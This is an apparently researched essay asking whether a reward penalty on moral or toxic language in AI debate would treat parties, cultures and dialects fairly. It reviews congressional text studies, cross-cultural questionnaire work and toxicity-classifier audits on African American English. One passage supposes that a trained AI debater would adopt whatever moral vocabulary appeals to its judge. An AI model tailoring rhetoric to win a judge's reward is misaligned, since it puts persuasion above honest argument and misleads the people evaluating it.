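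The post also shows that the choice of a single word can change the result. Haidt first used "respect" as a test word for authority and found that it leaned Democratic. A reader objected that liberals often speak of respecting people's dignity, so Haidt replaced it with "obedience", which leaned Republican. He later found that "respect the rights" was a strongly Democratic phrase. The distributed dictionary method uses "respect" as one of its four seed words for the virtue side of authority, so that measure could lean Democratic too.

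Haidt found the words "liberty" and "freedom" more common among Republicans. He treats liberty as a moral foundation separate from the five that most detectors cover. A detector built on those five could miss a good deal of conservative moral argument, and a debater who relied on such argument would escape some of the penalty for moral language.

Larger studies of politicians have not given a consistent answer. *Speaking Different Languages or Reading from the Same Script?* (2016) tested four theories about the values in political language and found little reliable evidence that Democratic and Republican politicians differ in the ways the theories predict. A 2020 study by Jeremy Frimer examined State of the Union addresses, floor speeches and party platforms. According to Wang and Inbar, the links it found between ideology and moral language were inconsistent and varied with the dictionary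 used. If so, the choice of dictionary for a penalty could affect which party is penalized more.

### Moral language and political power

Earlier studies had also sampled different years, and Wang and Inbar suspected that this contributed to the conflicting results, because a party's moral language might change as it gained or lost power. They used the distributed dictionary method to give each text ten scores, one for each side of each moral foundation.

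Their first dataset contained 687,360 tweets that 578 congressional accounts posted between January 2016 and January 2018. Democrats scored higher on all ten measures, including those for loyalty, authority and purity. The gaps ranged from 0.19 standard deviations for the virtue side of loyalty to 0.39 for the vice side of fairness (words like "cheat" and "injustice"). If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.39 means the average Democratic score is higher than about 65% of Republican scores. The two groups overlap a great deal, but a penalty for moral words, applied to thousands of such texts, would lower Democrats' scores noticeably more.

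Overall, the scores agreed well with human judgments (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their errors could still differ between the parties.

Both parties moralized more after Donald Trump's election in November 2016, but the Democrats' increase was larger on nine of the ten measures. It reached 0.45 standard deviations for the vice sides of care and fairness, while the largest Republican increase was 0.22. An outrage detector would probably show the same skew in congressional posts. PsyPost's *Nine recent studies that reveal the hidden psychology of American politics* describes an analysis of more than 2.2 million posts in which Democratic lawmakers contributed disproportionately to a rise in angry messages.

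Republicans controlled both the House and the Senate throughout the period of the tweets, so every Democrat in the sample belonged to the minority party. The tweets alone cannot show whether Democrats moralized more because of their party or because they were in the minority.

Wang and Inbar analyzed 2,630,688 speeches given on the floor of Congress from 1981 to 2017, when control of each chamber changed several times. The party gap nearly disappeared. Democrats scored higher on two of the ten measures, the virtue sides of care (by 0.15 standard deviations) and fairness (by 0.17), and the parties did not differ significantly on the other eight.

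Whether a party held the majority had a more consistent effect. In both chambers, the minority party scored higher on seven of the ten measures, and the effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans. The main exception was the virtue side of authority (seed words such as "obey" and "respect"), on which the majority scored higher in both chambers. In the House, the majority also scored higher on the virtue side of fairness.

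Wang and Inbar suggest two explanations. People whose group is under threat tend to defend its identity, and moral language lets them treat their own values as sacred and their opponents as wicked. A party that has lost also needs to mobilize its supporters, and moral language is effective at that. Neither explanation fully accounts for why losing the presidency had only small and mixed effects in the floor speeches, while Democrats' tweets changed sharply after the 2016 election. Trump may have been an unusually polarizing winner, or people may write differently on Twitter than they speak in Congress.

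Evidence from other countries is mixed too. In German debates about climate change and COVID-19, *Moralization in policy narratives* found that a party's ideology and whether it was in government or opposition both helped explain how it moralized. *Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends* found one consistent pattern in seven national parliaments: politicians from governing parties use a more positive tone than those in opposition. Tone is not the same as moral language, though. In parliamentary speeches on immigration from eight Western democracies, governing and opposition parties moralized about equally, and both moralized more when the parties' positions were further apart.

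If the American pattern carried over to debaters, a fixed penalty on moral language would fall more heavily on whichever side was out of power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the governing party moralizes in 30% of its passages and the opposition in 35%. With the error rates assumed earlier for style B, the detector would flag 31% of the governing party's passages and 34.5% of the opposition's. At λ = 0.2, the opposition would lose 0.007 more reward per debate, and the other party would take on that loss after a change of power. The loss is small, but a debater whose side is out of power now would still bear it, even if it averaged out over forty years. A designer who checked the penalty for political balance before an election would have to check it again afterward.

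Losing an election could affect an AI debater's language only through the text it learns from or quotes. Simmons found that models adopt the moral vocabulary of a political identity when asked to. A model arguing the opposition's case on a current bill might likewise adopt the tone of recent opposition speeches, but nobody has tested this. The side out of power also usually attacks existing policy, so a penalty on such language might weigh more on arguments for change than on arguments for keeping that policy, whichever party made it.

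### Speaking to supporters and to everyone

The clearest party differences among politicians come from primary campaigns, where candidates compete for their own side's votes. *Mapping moral language on US presidential primary campaigns reveals rhetorical networks* (Hackenburg, Brady and Tsakiris, 2023) covers all 139,412 tweets that 39 candidates posted during the 2016 and 2020 primaries. Democrats used proportionally more words of care and fairness, and Republicans used more words of authority and purity. Republicans also used more loyalty words, but that difference was not statistically significant.

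The differences were large, with the party averages for care 2.35 standard deviations apart. That is about six times the biggest gap in Wang and Inbar's tweets, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because a candidate's average over a whole campaign varies much less than an account's average for one day. Still, a program using only the moral words sorted the 2016 candidates into two groups that matched the parties exactly.

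Even so, both parties used care more than any other foundation. Democratic candidates also used the five foundations in nearly the same proportions in 2016, when a Democrat was president, as in 2020, when a Republican was. Losing power may therefore change how much a party moralizes more than which foundations it uses. This reading is tentative because the 2016 sample included only three Democrats and the study included no Republican primary from 2020.

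Individual candidates departed from their party's habits. Trump used more fairness language than any other Republican in 2016, but with words that Democrats did not use. The Democrats Andrew Yang and Tulsi Gabbard used so much loyalty and purity language that their vocabulary moved toward the Republicans'. When candidates within one party differ this much, a debater's party label poorly predicts the penalty it receives.

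The audience may explain why moral language differs between primaries and floor speeches. In *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, Kraft and Klemmensen (2023) argue that politicians can safely use distinctive moral appeals when they know their listeners share their values, but have reason to be vague in front of a mixed public. They cite earlier work in which party differences in moral messages faded after the primaries.

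Ordinary people also adapt their moral language to their audience, though perhaps not equally on the left and right. *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company* (Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel, 2025) compared how more than a million Reddit users wrote in forums for their own political side and in general forums, such as those on music or parenting. *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context* (Dolan, 2025) reports that right-leaning users moralized their political views more among allies, while left-leaning users did so about equally in both settings. The same detector could therefore find a different balance of moral language between left and right in a partisan forum than in a general one.

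This makes it hard to choose a fair test set for a penalty. An AI debater addresses one judge whose sympathies it may not know, which is more like speaking to a politically mixed audience than to primary voters. A designer who measured the skew on campaign tweets would probably overestimate it. Politicians are also a small, practiced group trying to win votes, so even their most neutral speeches may not reflect how other people argue.

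### The same words with different meanings

Kraft and Klemmensen compared 349 major American and British speeches, some addressed to the whole nation and some to party gatherings. The American ones were State of the Union addresses and convention speeches, the kind of text that Graham and colleagues had set aside. Using an updated moral foundations dictionary to count words, they found none of the systematic party differences the theory predicts. Left and right also used the most common individual moral words at similar rates.

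They then asked whether the two sides meant the same thing by these words. They removed the moral word from each sentence that had one and turned the rest of the sentence into a vector. If the vectors for sentences about loyalty are closer together within a party than between parties, each party uses loyalty words in its own contexts. In the United States, loyalty was the only foundation with signs of such a difference, and the evidence was weak. In Britain, the clearest difference was in fairness words. It was stronger in speeches to party conferences than in the Queen's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans.

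In the 2016 presidential debates, Hillary Clinton said that the wealthy should pay their "fair share" of taxes, and Donald Trump used the same phrase about the defense budgets of NATO countries. Both were arguing about fairness, but the dictionary also scored each of them for care because "share" is on its list of care words.

A word list would score the two uses of "fair share" alike, which is correct if both are equally moralized. A detector that takes the rest of the sentence into account might not. For example, a classifier trained mostly on arguments about taxes could learn to treat "fair share" as moral language near "wealthy" but as ordinary budget talk near "NATO". Its error rates would then differ between the two uses, while the word list's would not.

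The example also shows the method's weak point. Clinton and Trump were talking about different subjects, so the difference in context may reflect what each wanted to discuss more than what each meant by fairness. Kraft and Klemmensen acknowledge that context and topic are hard to separate. Wang and Inbar had the same problem when they sorted the congressional tweets into 77 topics. Party, period and moral language were related to almost all of the topics, so a difference in moral words could always be partly a difference in subject.

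*Similar moral values, different agendas* (2026), the most recent large study of Congress, analyzed 1,578,057 posts by members from 2019 to 2023. Democrats and Republicans did not differ meaningfully in the kinds of moral language they used, but they used it about different issues. For example, Republicans used the language of harm and care to attack Democratic economic policies, while Democrats used it to attack Trump's immigration policies.

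Equal overall use of moral words doesn't ensure that a penalty on them would be fair in each debate, because usage, like error rates, can balance overall and still be lopsided on individual issues. If Democrats moralize more about immigration and Republicans more about the economy, a penalty could favor the Republican side in a debate on immigration and the Democratic side in a debate on the economy, even if the yearly totals were equal. An audit would have to compare the two sides issue by issue.

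By contrast, Burnett and Atari (2026) report that the two parties had "distinct moral profiles". In *The Moral Values of Congress*, they scored 17 million statements from congressional hearings between 1873 and 2023. But the parties' ideological makeup changed greatly over those 150 years, which is partly why Wang and Inbar left out the decades before 1981. A difference between Democrats and Republicans across the whole period may therefore be weak evidence of a difference between liberals and conservatives.

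Presidential debates come closest to AI debate, because both candidates answer the same questions in front of the same audience. Kraft and Klemmensen examined the presidential and vice-presidential debates from 1960 to 2016. Democrats used more words of care, loyalty and authority than Republicans, although only the loyalty gap was significant at the 5% level. The parties used the loyalty and authority words in much the same contexts, so a difference in meaning does not explain those two gaps.

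The pattern from the questionnaires did not appear in these debates, even with the topic and audience held constant. If anything, a penalty on all moral words would have hurt the Democrats more, partly for using the vocabulary that the theory assigns to conservatives. Kraft and Klemmensen suggest that Democratic candidates may have been courting conservative voters or trying to unite a more varied coalition. Training would give an AI debater a similar reason to use the other side's moral vocabulary whenever that vocabulary appealed to the judge.

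## Surveys and text studies across countries: do moral vocabularies differ by culture?

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and researchers built most of the word lists in English. People in other countries weigh the moral foundations differently when they answer questionnaires. It is harder to tell whether they also use different moral words, because scores in Japanese and English may not measure the same thing.

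### Why fairness became two foundations

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire worked poorly outside the West. According to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, the questionnaire's five-foundation model did not fit the answers in a study of 27 countries. Critics also objected that the theory neglected equality and that its idea of fairness left out the separate belief that people should get what they have earned.

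Atari, Haidt and colleagues responded with a new version, the MFQ-2, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) The MFQ-2 replaces fairness with equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution). One equality item is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and one proportionality item is that people who work harder should end up with more.

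The main test covered 3,902 people in Argentina, Belgium, Chile, Colombia, Egypt, France, Ireland, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Nigeria, Peru, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. About 205 people in each country answered in one of six languages. Scores on equality and proportionality had a slightly positive correlation, averaging 0.21 and ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the Emirates. If the two were opposites, people who scored high on one would have scored low on the other.

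Across the 19 countries, the link with politics resembled the American one. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right. With the other five scores held constant, people who scored one point higher on equality were on average 0.57 points further left, and those who scored one point higher on care were 0.25 points further left. Those who scored one point higher on authority were 0.55 points further right. Higher scores on proportionality, loyalty and purity were also associated with being further right, but less strongly.

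Some detectors capture equality better than proportionality. The distributed dictionary method's seed words for the virtue of fairness include "equality" but no word for merit or desert, so it would probably give a higher fairness score to an argument for equal incomes than to one for paying people what they have earned. Since equality leans left and proportionality leans right, a penalty based on that score could fall more heavily on the left. The seed words for the vice, such as "cheat" and "fraud", fit proportionality better, so the gap may be smaller when debaters complain about wrongdoing.

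*Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) is a plan for testing a German translation on about 1,200 people, and contains no data yet. Musa and colleagues predict that conservatism will correlate at 0.15 or more with proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and that liberalism will do the same with equality. They also expect that the loyalty and purity items may matter less to people in a secular country.

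Other findings limit how far the American pattern extends. In the United States, care and equality form one cluster, and the other four foundations form a second. Among the 19 countries, Atari and colleagues found that division only in Ireland and New Zealand. Peru had two clusters that grouped the foundations differently, and in the other 16 countries all six foundations formed a single cluster. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, which re-analyzed answers from trainee teachers in Ghana, also found only weak support for the division. Even some American groups may not fit the pattern. *Remapping the foundations of morality* cites a meta-analysis in which the original five foundations had almost no correlation with political orientation in Black samples.

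### Measurement invariance

Average answers on the MFQ-2, on a scale from 1 to 5, differed a good deal between countries:

| Foundation | Lowest average | Highest average | Item baselines that differed between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 | 5% |
| Equality | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 | 22% |
| Proportionality | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 | 11% |
| Loyalty | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 | 25% |
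| Authority | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 | 17% |
| Purity | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 | 40% |

The last column concerns measurement invariance, which means that a scale measures the same thing in the same way in every group. For one questionnaire item, the expected answer can be written as

answer = a + b × concern

Here b is how steeply answers rise with a person's moral concern, and a is the baseline they rise from. To check invariance, researchers test first whether the same items belong together in each country, then whether b is the same, and then whether a is. If the baselines differ, two countries with equal concern for purity can have different average answers.

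Atari and colleagues accept comparisons of averages when up to 25% of the baselines differ between countries. Purity, which shows one of the widest gaps between countries, exceeds that limit, so they advise caution in comparing its averages. Japan's low scores on nearly everything may also partly reflect a reluctance to choose high numbers on any rating scale. An invariance test identifies items that behave differently from the rest, so it would not detect a habit that lowered every answer equally.

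The same reasoning applies to word lists. The earlier formula for a detector's flag rate can be rearranged as

flag rate = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

The share of passages a word list flags equals its false positive rate plus the share of passages that moralize multiplied by the difference between its true and false positive rates. Suppose speakers of two languages both moralize in 30% of their passages. An English list with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 31% of the English passages. If its translation has the same true positive rate but a false positive rate of 20%, it flags 38% of the passages in the other language, which looks like a cultural difference although none exists. If the translation also flagged only 57% of moralized passages, the two errors would offset each other and its overall flag rate would return to about 31%.

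A translated word list can produce false positives by flagging polite phrases. Suppose an English list counts "honored" as a word of authority, and a translator renders it as the German "geehrt". Formal German speeches and letters often open with "Sehr geehrte Damen und Herren", literally "very honored ladies and gentlemen", which carries no more moral weight than "Dear Sir or Madam". If an English and a German debater give the same speech of ten passages, three of them moralized, the list might catch all three in both languages but also flag the German greeting. At λ = 0.2, the German debater then loses 0.08 instead of 0.06. Deleting "geehrt" from the list would prevent this, but the list would then miss a German argument that veterans ought to be "geehrt".

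Religious wording caused a related problem in the MFQ-2. The purity item that varied most between countries says that people should treat the body like a temple that houses something sacred. Answers to it also tracked authority more closely than purity. Some respondents may read it as a figure of speech about health, and others as a statement of faith.

### English and Japanese tweets

Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*, compared moral language in about a million English tweets and 746,000 Japanese ones from March to September 2016. They searched for tweets containing words such as "moral" and "immoral", or their Japanese equivalents. More than 80% of the 10,000 English-language users whose locations they checked lived in Western countries, mostly the United States.

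The researchers labeled the English tweets with the original moral foundations dictionary, which has 324 words and stems, and the Japanese tweets with a Japanese version of 718 terms. For each tweet, a program calculated each of the five foundations' share of the matched dictionary words and chose the foundation with the largest share as the label. For example, a tweet with two care words and one authority word was labeled as care.

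Authority was the most common label in both English and Japanese tweets, and fairness was the least common. Care and authority were relatively more common in English, while fairness, loyalty and purity were relatively more common in Japanese. Singh and colleagues describe purity as the largest difference, but their test statistics are largest for loyalty, by a factor of about four.

These are shares of the moral words in a tweet, so they do not show whether moral words are more common in the English or the Japanese tweets. As a rough indication, about 36% of the English tweets and 43% of the Japanese ones remained after the program discarded those with no listed word. A penalty based on these dictionaries would therefore have affected a larger share of the Japanese tweets. But the Japanese dictionary has more than twice as many entries, and nobody labeled a sample of these tweets by hand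 to check whether the two dictionaries are equally accurate. Singh and colleagues chose matching dictionaries to make the measurements equivalent, but the dictionaries' shared origin only makes equivalence more plausible and does not confirm it.

The questionnaire results are a further reason for doubt. Japan had the lowest loyalty score of the 19 countries, and its respondents rated loyalty no higher than authority, yet loyalty was more prominent in Japanese tweets than in English ones. Perhaps people who tweet about morality differ from survey respondents, or people write about group ties without valuing them highly. The Japanese word list may also match ordinary words for groups more often than the English list does. The published data cannot separate these explanations.

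### Parties in the European Parliament

Researchers can use the European Parliament to test whether the American pattern holds where there are more than two parties. In *Moral rhetoric in discrete choice models*, Szép, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2023) collected up to 100 recent tweets from each of 328 members in April 2021, in 26 languages. They used a language model that places sentences from many languages in one space of meanings, rather than translating a word list. They scored each tweet by its similarity to the words in an English moral dictionary, with separate scores for the virtue and vice sides of the five foundations.

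Szép and colleagues found no prominent difference between left and right, in contrast to the American pattern. The far-right group, Identity and Democracy, scored highest on all ten measures, although its score for the virtue of fairness was low relative to its other scores. Two large groups near the center, Renew and the European People's Party, scored lowest.

This suggests that if debaters adopted the language of these parties, a penalty on all moral words would favor a centrist answer over a far-right one but treat the moderate left and moderate right much alike. Comparing Democrats and Republicans would not reveal this skew.

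The evidence is thin, however, as it consists of a chart of group averages without statistical tests. Differences between the groups may also reflect language rather than party, because each group draws its members from particular countries. If the model placed Italian tweets closer to the English moral words than Swedish tweets, a group with many Italians would appear to moralize more. When Szép and colleagues checked their method on 30 questionnaire sentences, it gave the right foundation for 27, but 30 sentences cannot show that it works equally well in 26 languages.

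Left and right may also be the wrong labels. Szép and colleagues cite a Finnish survey in which a person's left-right position could not be used as a proxy for their liberal-conservative position. A European party can support both generous welfare and traditional morals, so an audit that sorts arguments only into left and right could miss a penalty on morally traditional arguments.

### Moral words on Weibo

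*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (Li, Wang and Cao, 2025) examined whether moral-emotional words increase reposts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Earlier research had found that they do on Twitter. In 189,872 posts, the study counted 1,957 moral-emotional words, which appear in both a Chinese moral dictionary and a Chinese emotion dictionary.

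The effect depended on the subject. Posts about the conduct of front-line officials, such as police officers, got 34% more reposts for each additional moral-emotional word per 100 characters. For posts about how the education system is run, the increase was 4%, and it disappeared when the researchers limited the influence of accounts that posted repeatedly. Posts about gender-based violence got 16% fewer reposts for each additional moral-emotional word per 100 characters.

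Li and colleagues suggest that moral-emotional language spreads best when readers can blame a particular person. That is plausible, but they assigned a type of blame to each subject themselves rather than asking readers whom they blamed. Weibo's moderators may also treat the three subjects differently. Li and colleagues cite similar reversals in research on the #MeToo movement, so the variation is not unique to Chinese. Because the study had no English posts, it cannot show that Chinese users moralize more or less than others.

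If persuasion varied the way reposting does, a single λ would be too small for a debate about a brutal police officer and too large for one about school admissions.

### A penalty built on an English list

An English list may work reasonably well when both debaters write in English. A poorly translated list does limited harm when both debaters use the same language, because many of its mistakes affect them equally. If both open with the German greeting, each loses the same 0.02, and each can learn to drop it with little effect on its argument. The mistakes matter more when one side needs the affected words to make its case, as in a debate about religious education that depends on what a community holds sacred.

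The risk is greater when one detector scores human debaters from several countries, or when only one debater relies on translated testimony, because false matches can then affect only one side. A designer would need hand-labeled passages in each language to estimate both error rates, and even those labels would be uncertain because annotators from different countries disagree. Switching to a toxicity detector would not avoid the problem, since toxicity scores also differ by language.

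None of this shows that an English word list favors Western speakers. A translated list can miss moral language as easily as it can overcount it, so researchers have to measure the direction of the skew in each language. Questionnaire averages can't replace that measurement. For example, Egyptians rated purity far higher than the Irish did, but a debater from Cairo may never mention purity when arguing about water prices.

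## Audits of toxicity classifiers on dialect, identity terms and languages

Most research on whether detectors treat groups of speakers differently concerns toxicity, not moral language. It is still relevant to AI debate because a designer might base a penalty on a toxicity detector, since ready-made versions are free and easy to use. The audits also show how a classifier trained on labeled text can learn to penalize a group for its vocabulary.

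### Identity terms

Early toxicity classifiers from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). The same calculation gives 11% for "black", close to the overall rate of 9.6%.

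In that data, treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity was right more often than not, but wrong for almost anyone who used the word to describe themselves. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had checked the labels for accuracy before users discovered the problem. Even when every label is correct, a classifier can be skewed if few of its training comments use a word innocently.

To measure the fault, Dixon and colleagues built 77,000 test sentences by inserting identity terms into fixed templates. Half the sentences were harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and half were toxic ("I hate all ___"). Only the inserted term changes within a template, so differences in how people use the terms cannot explain a gap in their scores. False positive rates varied widely between terms. However, the sentences are short and artificial, and one word probably affects the score of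 a long debate speech less.

Other researchers have found similar pairs of sentences. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers marked "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight". In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier. The classifier gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a score of 0.68, and the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" a score of 0.90. At a cutoff of 0.7, only the second would count as toxic.

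In a debate about whether a religious employer may refuse to hire gay applicants, both sides have to say "gay", so some of the false flags would cancel out. If the side alleging discrimination still received one extra false flag per ten passages, it would lose 0.02 more reward at λ = 0.2.

### Classifiers and African American English

A classifier can also penalize the way a group writes, whatever the subject. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. In African American English (AAE), the second sentence can mean the same as the first, with no insult intended.

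Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers. Crowd workers had labeled the 24,783 tweets in the first as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and the 99,996 tweets in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. A separate model estimated from each tweet's words how likely the tweet was to be in AAE. That estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the first collection and 0.355 with the "abusive" label in the second. The correlations with hate speech were much weaker, at −0.057 in the first and 0.141 in the second.

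The team then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it had not seen. They compared AAE with white-aligned English, meaning language typical of places with many white residents. For each label, the table gives the share of tweets without that label that the classifier wrongly marked as having it.

| Collection and label | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First: offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
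| First: hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| First: neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second: abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second: hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Second: none of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The first classifier wrongly marked nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, about five times the rate for white-aligned tweets. For hate speech, its error rate was higher on white-aligned tweets, perhaps because it labeled so many AAE tweets as offensive instead. The second classifier had a higher error rate on AAE tweets for both abusive and hateful language.

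The rows for "neither" and "none of these" also show that both classifiers more often gave white-aligned tweets a clean label when annotators had not. A penalty based on these classifiers would therefore wrongly spare more white-aligned speech as well as wrongly penalize more AAE.

A designer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed all of this. The first classifier correctly classified 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones, so it would have seemed to work better on AAE. Annotators had marked most of that collection as offensive, so a classifier that labels nearly every AAE tweet offensive will usually match their labels.

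The first collection came from a Twitter search for terms on an online list of hate speech, so even its inoffensive tweets tend to contain words that a classifier associates with abuse. The 46.3% is therefore not the rate an ordinary AAE speaker would face.

### Is the gap real?

A model inferred the dialect of these tweets, and this method could have produced part of the gap. Other researchers had trained the model on 59 million tweets with known locations and on census data, to learn which words are typical of areas with many Black residents. If those words include swear words that annotators often mark as offensive, a tweet containing them is more likely both to be classified as AAE and to be labeled offensive.

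Sap and colleagues partly answered this by running the first classifier on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. It gave tweets by African American users an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, against 13.5% for tweets by white users. When the team sorted a different set of ordinary tweets by inferred dialect, the averages were 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. The gap by race should be smaller, because many African Americans write AAE only some of the time or not at all. But inferring the dialect may also have exaggerated the gap between dialects.

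Comparing ordinary tweets in this way also assumes that AAE tweets are no more toxic, on average, than others. Sap and colleagues state this assumption and say that testing it would require a deep understanding of each community's norms for profanity. If the assumption is wrong, part of the gap comes from a difference in usage.

The false positive rates in the table do not depend on this assumption, because they count only tweets that annotators had judged free of the label in question. They do depend on the annotators' judgment. Annotators were less likely to call AAE tweets offensive when Sap and colleagues told them the likely dialect, which suggests that some of the original labels were mistakes. If so, the true false positive rate for AAE is probably above 46.3%, because the calculation counts a flag on a harmless tweet as correct whenever the annotators made the same mistake as the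 classifier.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five labeled Twitter collections. They ran the classifiers on ordinary tweets by users whose language the same dialect model had classed as AAE or white-aligned. All five flagged the AAE tweets more often under at least one label. The largest gap was for "offensive", which was assigned to 17.3% of AAE tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned ones, a ratio of 2.65. The only significant exception was a "racism" label that hardly any tweets received. They then compared tweets that contain the same word, to try to narrow the usage difference between the two groups.

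They then looked only at tweets containing a slur that many Black Americans have reclaimed as a friendly term. The word was 15 times as common in the AAE tweets. Among tweets with this word, the ratio for "offensive" fell from 2.65 to 1.2. The same classifier labeled 57.8% of these AAE tweets as hate speech, against 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. The reversal for hate speech makes some sense, since the word is more likely to be an insult when a white person uses it.

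Comparing only tweets that contained the same word did not always shrink the gap. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, another classifier's ratio for "hate" rose from 1.8 to 2.7. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that other words could explain the remaining gaps, and that a firm answer would require tweets with reliable labels for both race and abuse.

### Grammar and swear words

These results could be due to profanity rather than bias against the dialect itself. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias Toward African American English*. They trained newer classifiers on the same two collections that Sap and colleagues had used, and replaced each swear word in about 6,000 AAE tweets with a milder one of similar meaning.

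The share the first classifier marked as offensive fell from 96.2% to 64.1%. The second classifier's "abusive" share fell from 67.8% to 51.0%, and its "hate" share fell from 27.9% to 5.5%. Swear words therefore account for a large part of the flags.

AAE grammar seemed to have little effect on whether tweets were marked as offensive. Harris and colleagues searched 50,000 AAE tweets for four kinds of construction, such as "he be working out" (he works out regularly). The first classifier marked 28.5% of all the tweets as offensive, and between 27.9% and 28.7% of those with each of the three more common constructions. The fourth was too rare to judge.

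This is weaker evidence than the swear-word test. All the tweets were in AAE, so the comparison shows only that tweets with these constructions fared no worse than other AAE tweets. Harris and colleagues leave to future work a test of how a classifier would score the same sentence in Standard American English. Their search also covered only a short list of simple phrases.

The profanity explanation also doesn't show that the classifiers are unbiased. After the replacements, the first classifier still marked 64.1% of the tweets as offensive, more than twice the share among all AAE tweets. Some of those tweets may have been truly angry, and others still contained swear words. The researchers checked a sample of 50 by hand and found that the rewording had removed all swearing and kept the meaning in 78% of them.

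Whether a swear word should count as offensive depends on the definition. If "offensive" covers any profanity, then flagging "I saw his ass yesterday" is correct, and the gap between dialects reflects a difference in usage. If it means rudeness to someone, the flag is a mistake, because AAE speakers do not take the sentence as rude. A moral-language detector could have the same problem with any word that is moral in one community and ordinary in another, such as "respect" or "blessed".

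### Later audits

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, draw on research into "mock impoliteness", the joking insults that some LGBTQ people exchange as a way of coping with hostility. A friendly insult can use the same words as a hostile one, so a tool that scores only the words cannot tell them apart. The authors warn that toxicity tools that ignore the purpose of these insults could harm LGBTQ people, whom moderation is partly meant to protect.

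The findings on dialect also hold for newer classifiers. *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze, 2022) found that annotators had disproportionately labeled tweets in African American English, and tweets in a masculine style, as hateful and offensive. Classifiers based on BERT, a language model that uses a word's context, reproduced the pattern.

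*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) compared six tools on tweets, YouTube film reviews and two collections of interviews. Three tools measure toxicity (Perspective and two versions of the open-source Detoxify), and three measure positive or negative sentiment. The team copied more than 1,800 entries from a dictionary of African American expressions and counted how often they occurred in each sentence.

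In all the settings, Perspective gave higher scores to text with more of these expressions, even after adjustment for swearing, grammar and other features. Leaving out sentences with swear words did not noticeably change the results. Spelling alone can matter. For example, Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24.

Resende and colleagues also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings, one scoring very high and the other very low. In the interviews, the higher-scoring sentence had more of the listed expressions in 77% of 243 pairs, and fewer in only 12%. In the film reviews, the figures were much closer, at 48% and 37%.

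The list of expressions is a weak point, however. In the interviews, African American speakers used 0.96 listed expressions per sentence and white speakers from Ohio used 0.97, and the film reviews show no real difference either. The list must therefore match a lot of ordinary English, so longer sentences will contain more matches whatever their dialect. The tweets do show a clear difference, but there were only 500.

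The two sentiment tools that use word lists were less biased than the tools that learn from examples. This may be because a list gives an unfamiliar word no score, whereas a trained classifier can associate it with abuse. The same property could make a moral word list miss moral claims in AAE, which would spare AAE speakers a penalty.

Ghimire's test of toxic-bert used far more tweets, 10,000 in AAE and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for Standard American English, a ratio that Ghimire gives as 1.8. The ratio for "identity hate" was 8.8, but both averages were low (0.046 and 0.005). Half of the AAE tweets scored below about 0.05 for toxicity, so a minority with high scores produced most of the gap.

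Ghimire, an independent researcher, used the same dialect model as the earlier audits and kept only tweets that it classified with more than 80% confidence. This selects the most distinctive AAE, which may exaggerate the gap. Ghimire also reports higher false positive rates for AAE at every useful cutoff, but calculated them by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless.

Based on these results, the table shows how much more reward an AAE speaker would lose under a penalty with λ = 0.2. The third row is for a Black speaker instead.

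| Audit and measure | AAE or Black authors | White-aligned, standard English or white authors | Extra loss of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
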